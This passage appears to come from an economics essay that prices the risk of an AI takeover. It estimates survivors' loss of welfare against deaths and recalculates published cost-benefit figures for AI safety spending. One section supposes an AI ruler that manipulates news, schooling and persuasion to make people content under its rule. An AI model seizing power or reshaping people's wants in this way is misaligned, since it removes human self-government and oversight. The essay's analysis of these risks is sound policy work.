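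Experiments suggest that the refusal has other causes. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and to say whether they would leave. He found that 46% chose to stay when told only that their real lives were different, and 87% when told that they were really in prison. If people cared only about contact with reality, most should have left in both cases. Many seem to prefer whatever life they are used to. That preference would raise λ in a survey taken before a takeover and lower it in one taken long afterwards.

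The machine is also an imperfect comparison, because its users are deceived and alone. Survivors of a gentle takeover could have real friends, real children and a fairly accurate idea of who was in charge. Refusing the machine shows that people value things besides pleasure, but those things need not include political power.

### Overruling people about their own lives

A strong reply to all this is that people generally know their own lives better than anyone else does, and that telling them their happiness doesn't count is paternalistic. Outsiders also have a poor record of judging how happy other people are. According to *Adaptation and illness severity*, people without disabilities tend to imagine that life with one would be miserable, while disabled people report nearly the same happiness as everyone else. An analyst who dismissed survivors' contentment might be repeating that mistake.

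Everyone's wants also adapt to circumstances to some extent. Ageing athletes take up coaching, and few people regard their new ambitions as fake. Writers on health therefore distinguish adaptations that make a life better, such as learning new skills or finding new activities, from those that mostly hide how bad it is, such as denial and lowered expectations. An analyst who made this distinction would discount only some of the survivors' reported satisfaction. They would accept it from a survivor who had discovered a love of music, but discount it from one who no longer remembered that people used to choose their governments.

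The charge of paternalism is weaker against the colostomy result, because the patients themselves said how much they would sacrifice. An analyst can respect people's authority over their own lives and still ask them a better question than how satisfied they feel. The charge is also weaker when the purpose is to decide on precautions today, because the people who fear AI rule now are the same people who might later be content with it. An analyst who relies only on their later answers overrules their earlier ones.

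### A ruler that shapes its subjects' wants

Unlike an illness, an AI in power could try to persuade people that they are happy. It could influence news, schooling and conversation, and it might find it easier to change what people wanted than to provide it. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) lists persuasion, manipulation and training among the ways advanced AI could alter people's preferences. Standard welfare economics has trouble evaluating such changes because it judges outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences it takes as given.

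Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI could become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Ruan gives more weight to commitments that people hold knowingly, endorse on reflection and remain free to revise. On this view, giving people what they appear to want is not enough to make an outcome good for them. They also need real options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, and a part in governing the systems that shape their choices.

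That standard would rule out brainwashed approval, but it may prejudge the question. Nobody could leave permanent AI rule or help to govern it, so even a perfectly honest AI with well-informed, happy subjects would fail the standard. A hedonist would object that Ruan has made control part of the definition of a good life, so people without control lack one by definition. Ruan also gives no formula for how much to discount wants that AI has induced, so the theory supports a λ above zero but doesn't determine its value.

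Less extreme influence is harder to classify than the forced rewiring that Greenblatt counts as death, because parents, advertisers and governments all shape what people want. One test is whether people would still hold a preference after learning how they came to have it, but an AI that controlled what people learned could determine the result.

### Before, after or on reflection

An analyst can judge AI rule by the preferences people have before it begins, the preferences they have once they are used to it, or the preferences they would have if they understood life both with and without it well. This choice can change λ more than most of the evidence does. The table starts from 0.26, the value that Americans' survey answers imply for losing free elections, and uses the rates at which people adapt to disability.

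| Whose judgement counts | λ |
|---|---|
| People before the takeover | 0.26 |
| Survivors who have adapted by 30% | 0.18 |
| Survivors who have adapted by 50% | 0.13 |
| Survivors who have adapted completely | 0 |
| Survivors who would now pay 10% of their consumption to keep AI rule | −0.04 |

The table has no row for informed reflection because it could fall almost anywhere in the table. The natural judge would be someone who had lived under both systems, but no one would return to self-government after a permanent takeover. Even people who have lived in both conditions disagree. *Misremembering colostomies?* reports that patients whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with one much less than current patients did. Either the former patients remembered it as worse than it was, or the current patients no longer recognized what they were missing.

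An analyst can get closer to informed reflection by telling people about adaptation before asking what they would sacrifice. Researchers have tried this with disabilities. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise in which people thought about how their feelings after past events had faded. The exercise raised the quality of life they expected with paraplegia or an amputated leg, but it made no significant difference to how much time they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. If people think about political freedom in the same way, informed reflection would leave λ close to its value before the takeover.

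Preferences from before a takeover, corrected in that way, are the best basis for decisions about AI safety. The people who hold them will bear the burden of any precautions, and the AI does not yet rule them. Preferences from after a takeover are useful evidence about what life would feel like. But if we relied on them alone, an AI that took power and talked everyone into liking it would have a negative λ, and the more persuasive it was, the less reason there would seem to be to stop it.

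## Recalculating the estimates with survivors included

An estimate that counts deaths correctly but leaves out survivors' losses is too low. Many published estimates, however, assume that every takeover causes mass death. Correcting their death tolls lowers their totals, and adding survivors' losses may not fully offset that reduction.

### Too low compared with what

An analyst who counts only deaths gives a takeover an average severity of *d*, the fatality share. With survivors included, the severity is *d* + (1 − *d*)λ, so the true loss is larger by a factor of

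[*d* + (1 − *d*)λ] / *d*

Any positive λ makes this factor greater than 1. If λ is 0.3, the factor is 1.3 when half of humanity dies and 3.7 when one person in ten dies, because the second case leaves nine survivors for every death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) cancels out, so people who disagree about the price of a life can still agree on the factor. Safety regulators face a milder version of the same problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration's manual *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis* notes that nonfatal injuries are far more common than deaths, and values both.

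Shulman and Thornley assume that at least five in nine people die in a catastrophe. If their probability for AI covers takeovers in general, as Ord's 10% does, their figure is too low only if the full severity is above 5/9, which means

λ > (5/9 − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

λ has to exceed about 0.56 if a takeover would kill nobody, about 0.41 if it would kill a quarter of humanity, and about 0.11 if it would kill half. At Greenblatt's estimate of 51% killed, the threshold is about 0.09.

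The answer is different if the probability covers only events that kill at least 5 billion people, which is how Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe. Their death toll is then right for those events, but their total is too low if λ is positive, because it omits survivors' losses. At λ = 0.3, including the losses of the four in nine people who survive would add 24% to the total.

### Estimates that assume everyone dies

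Jones's model allows only two outcomes, extinction or a normal life, so no one survives a takeover. If his 1% is the chance of a takeover, his estimate is too low only if λ is above 1. But the 1% could also be an average person's risk of death, as his comparison with Covid-19 suggests. The model fits either reading because it describes one average person, for whom a 1% chance that everyone dies is the same as a 1% chance of being among the dead. On the second reading, the 1% already allows for survivors, and any positive λ makes his estimate too low.

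His published results also need a correction before survivors are included. They appear to be based on ten years of spending for the fall in risk but only one year for the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade would cost about $134,000 per American at today's incomes. In his model, that would lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. With all ten years of cost included and his other main assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk of extinction is zero.

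Larger risks still justify spending. To include survivors, an analyst can replace the chance of extinction in the model with *p* × [*d* + (1 − *d*)λ], the share of their remaining life's value that a person can expect to lose. Suppose the chance of takeover is 5%, the lowest of the survey medians Jones cites. If everyone would die, the best spending level is 8.3% of GDP a year. If half would die and the analyst counts only deaths, it is 0.6%. If the analyst also assumes that survivors would lose 30% of the value of their remaining lives (λ = 0.3), it rises to 3.6%, almost six times the deaths-only figure but less than half the extinction figure.

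In Growiec and Prettner's model, consumption never falls below the minimum needed to survive, so no fate is worse than death and λ cannot exceed 1. In one exercise, with 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and moderately high risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would prefer to do without the technology if the risk of immediate extinction exceeded 0.28%. If a takeover had an average severity of 0.3 instead of 1, the planner would accept a takeover risk of up to about 0.9%.

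The assumed level of consumption affects the result far more than that. The calculation again gives the published 0.28% only if people consume about 47,000 times the minimum. At 20 times the minimum, the planner would accept a 14% chance of extinction.

An estimate that assumes everyone dies can also be too low. Stix and colleagues use the midpoint of their range, $543.5 trillion, for both extinction and permanent disempowerment, or about $68,000 for each of 8 billion people. Survivors' losses alone would exceed that amount once λ passed 0.007 at $10 million per life, or 0.018 at the world average VSL of about $3.8 million.

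### A takeover that kills no one

A total that counts only deaths is zero when nobody dies, and multiplying it by a correction factor still gives zero. An analyst can instead calculate how large λ must be for the benefits of a particular measure to cover its cost.

Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Suppose that this money lowers the chance of a nonlethal takeover this decade by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. That is a tenth of the cut they assume for their whole package, and about a hundredth of the risk per decade that Ord's figure implies. With 330 million Americans, a VSL of $7 million and 7% discounting over ten years, the benefit is

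0.0001 × 330 million × $7 million × λ / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $117 billion × λ

The spending breaks even at λ ≈ 0.085, which is between a moderate and a serious injury on the Department of Transportation's scale. Each row of the next table changes one assumption, except the last, which changes both the population and the VSL.

| Assumption | Break-even λ |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.085 |
| 3% discount rate | 0.058 |
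| VSL of $14.2 million | 0.042 |
| Only Americans alive today count | 0.11 |
| $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) instead of a VSL | 0.13 |
| $0.75 million per life | 0.8 |
| All 8 billion people count, at $3.76 million per life | 0.007 |

The $14.2 million is the US Department of Transportation's current figure, about twice Shulman and Thornley's cautious minimum. Chevalier infers the $0.75 million from US spending on asteroid defence. If the government cared no more about a takeover than it seems to care about asteroids, people would have to find AI rule almost as bad as death for the spending to be worthwhile.

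Counting people in every country raises the estimate the most. At λ = 0.05, the measure would be worth about $6 billion to Americans and about $76 billion to everyone, so it would fail an American cost-benefit test but easily pass one for all countries together. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that some precautions against mass deaths are too expensive for one country but worthwhile for a group that shares the cost.

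All these thresholds depend on the assumed cut of 0.01 points, for which there is no direct evidence. Under Jones's main assumptions about how well spending works, $10 billion would lower a 1% risk by only about one-eightieth of that amount. The measure would then fail for the United States at any λ up to 1, even with the higher official VSL.

### Other death tolls and losses

The next table keeps the 0.01-point cut, the $7 million VSL and the 7% discount rate, but varies the death toll and the loss to survivors. If five in nine people died, as Shulman and Thornley assume, and the rest lost nothing, the cut would be worth $65 billion.

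| Fatality share *d* | Survivor's loss λ | Average severity | Multiple of the deaths-only total | Value of the cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | None (total is zero) | $12 billion |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | None (total is zero) | $35 billion |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.8 | −$9 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 | $22 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 3.7 | $43 billion |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.8 | $47 billion |
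| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | $65 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.3 | $76 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.03 | $109 billion |
| 1 | Any | 1 | 1 | $117 billion |

If λ is negative, the deaths-only total is too high. Preventing a takeover is harmful only if survivors' gains outweigh the deaths, which requires λ to be below −*d*/(1 − *d*). For that to happen, survivors' lives would have to become about 11% more valuable on average if one person in ten dies, and twice as valuable if half of people die.

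### Uncertain losses and unequal ones

Americans' answers about losing free elections imply a λ of 0.26 or 0.03, depending on how quickly we assume extra income stops mattering to people. If a takeover kills half of humanity, using the lower λ reduces the average severity only from 0.63 to about 0.52. If it kills nobody, using the lower λ reduces the value of the cut from $31 billion to $3.5 billion, so a measure costing $10 billion would no longer be worth it.

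The average λ also has to give more weight to takeovers that leave more survivors. Suppose half of takeovers kill 90% of people and leave the rest with a λ of 0.5, while the other half kill nobody and leave everyone with a λ of 0.1. The average fatality share is 0.45. The simple average of the two λs is 0.3, which would give a severity of 0.62. But ten times as many people survive the milder takeovers, so the weighted average is about 0.14 and the severity is 0.53.

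An average also may not show who loses. In the row where one person in ten dies and the others gain a fifth, the gains outweigh the deaths only because a gain to one person is counted as cancelling an equal loss to another. If losses count for more than 1.8 times as much as gains, the takeover does harm overall. Growiec and Prettner describe ways of adding up welfare that range from a simple total to one that counts only the worst-off person. They leave inequality out of their own calculations, and say this understates the harm a misaligned AI could do.

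### A price from small, private risks

A 1-in-10,000 cut in risk is small enough for the VSL to apply, but a takeover would affect everybody at once, unlike the risks economists use to estimate the VSL. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity may be less willing to accept a shared risk of extinction than individuals are to accept their own risk of death, because a population can replace individual losses by having children. Chevalier's asteroid figures suggest the opposite. Neither comparison covers people who survive a takeover but lose power, so it is unclear whether the ordinary VSL is too high or too low for them.

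Putting a dollar value on the whole risk, rather than on a small reduction in it, can produce sums that many people could not pay. With a 10% chance of a nonlethal takeover, a λ of 0.3 and a VSL of $10 million, the expected loss is $300,000 per person, more than three times US GDP per person.

### A permanent loss counted for one lifetime

Present-generation accounting stops when the last person alive today dies, even if AI rule continues. It also leaves out Americans born after 2025, who account for about a fifth of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. Leaving them out raises the break-even λ in the first table from 0.085 to 0.11.

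The share left out grows as the takeover moves further into the future. Jones values a life at a quarter less when the danger is ten years away, because the average person will then have 30 years left instead of 40. By the same rule, that person would lose half as much from a takeover in 20 years as from one today, and nothing from one in 40 years. Younger people would still lose something, but the total loss would be small even if AI rule lasted for thousands of years.

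Living people's concern for later generations can make up some of the difference. If each American would pay $100 a year for ten years, for their descendants' sake, to lower the chance of permanent disempowerment by one in 1,000, that concern alone would justify the $10 billion measure. If each would pay only $5 a year, it would justify less than a fifth of the cost.
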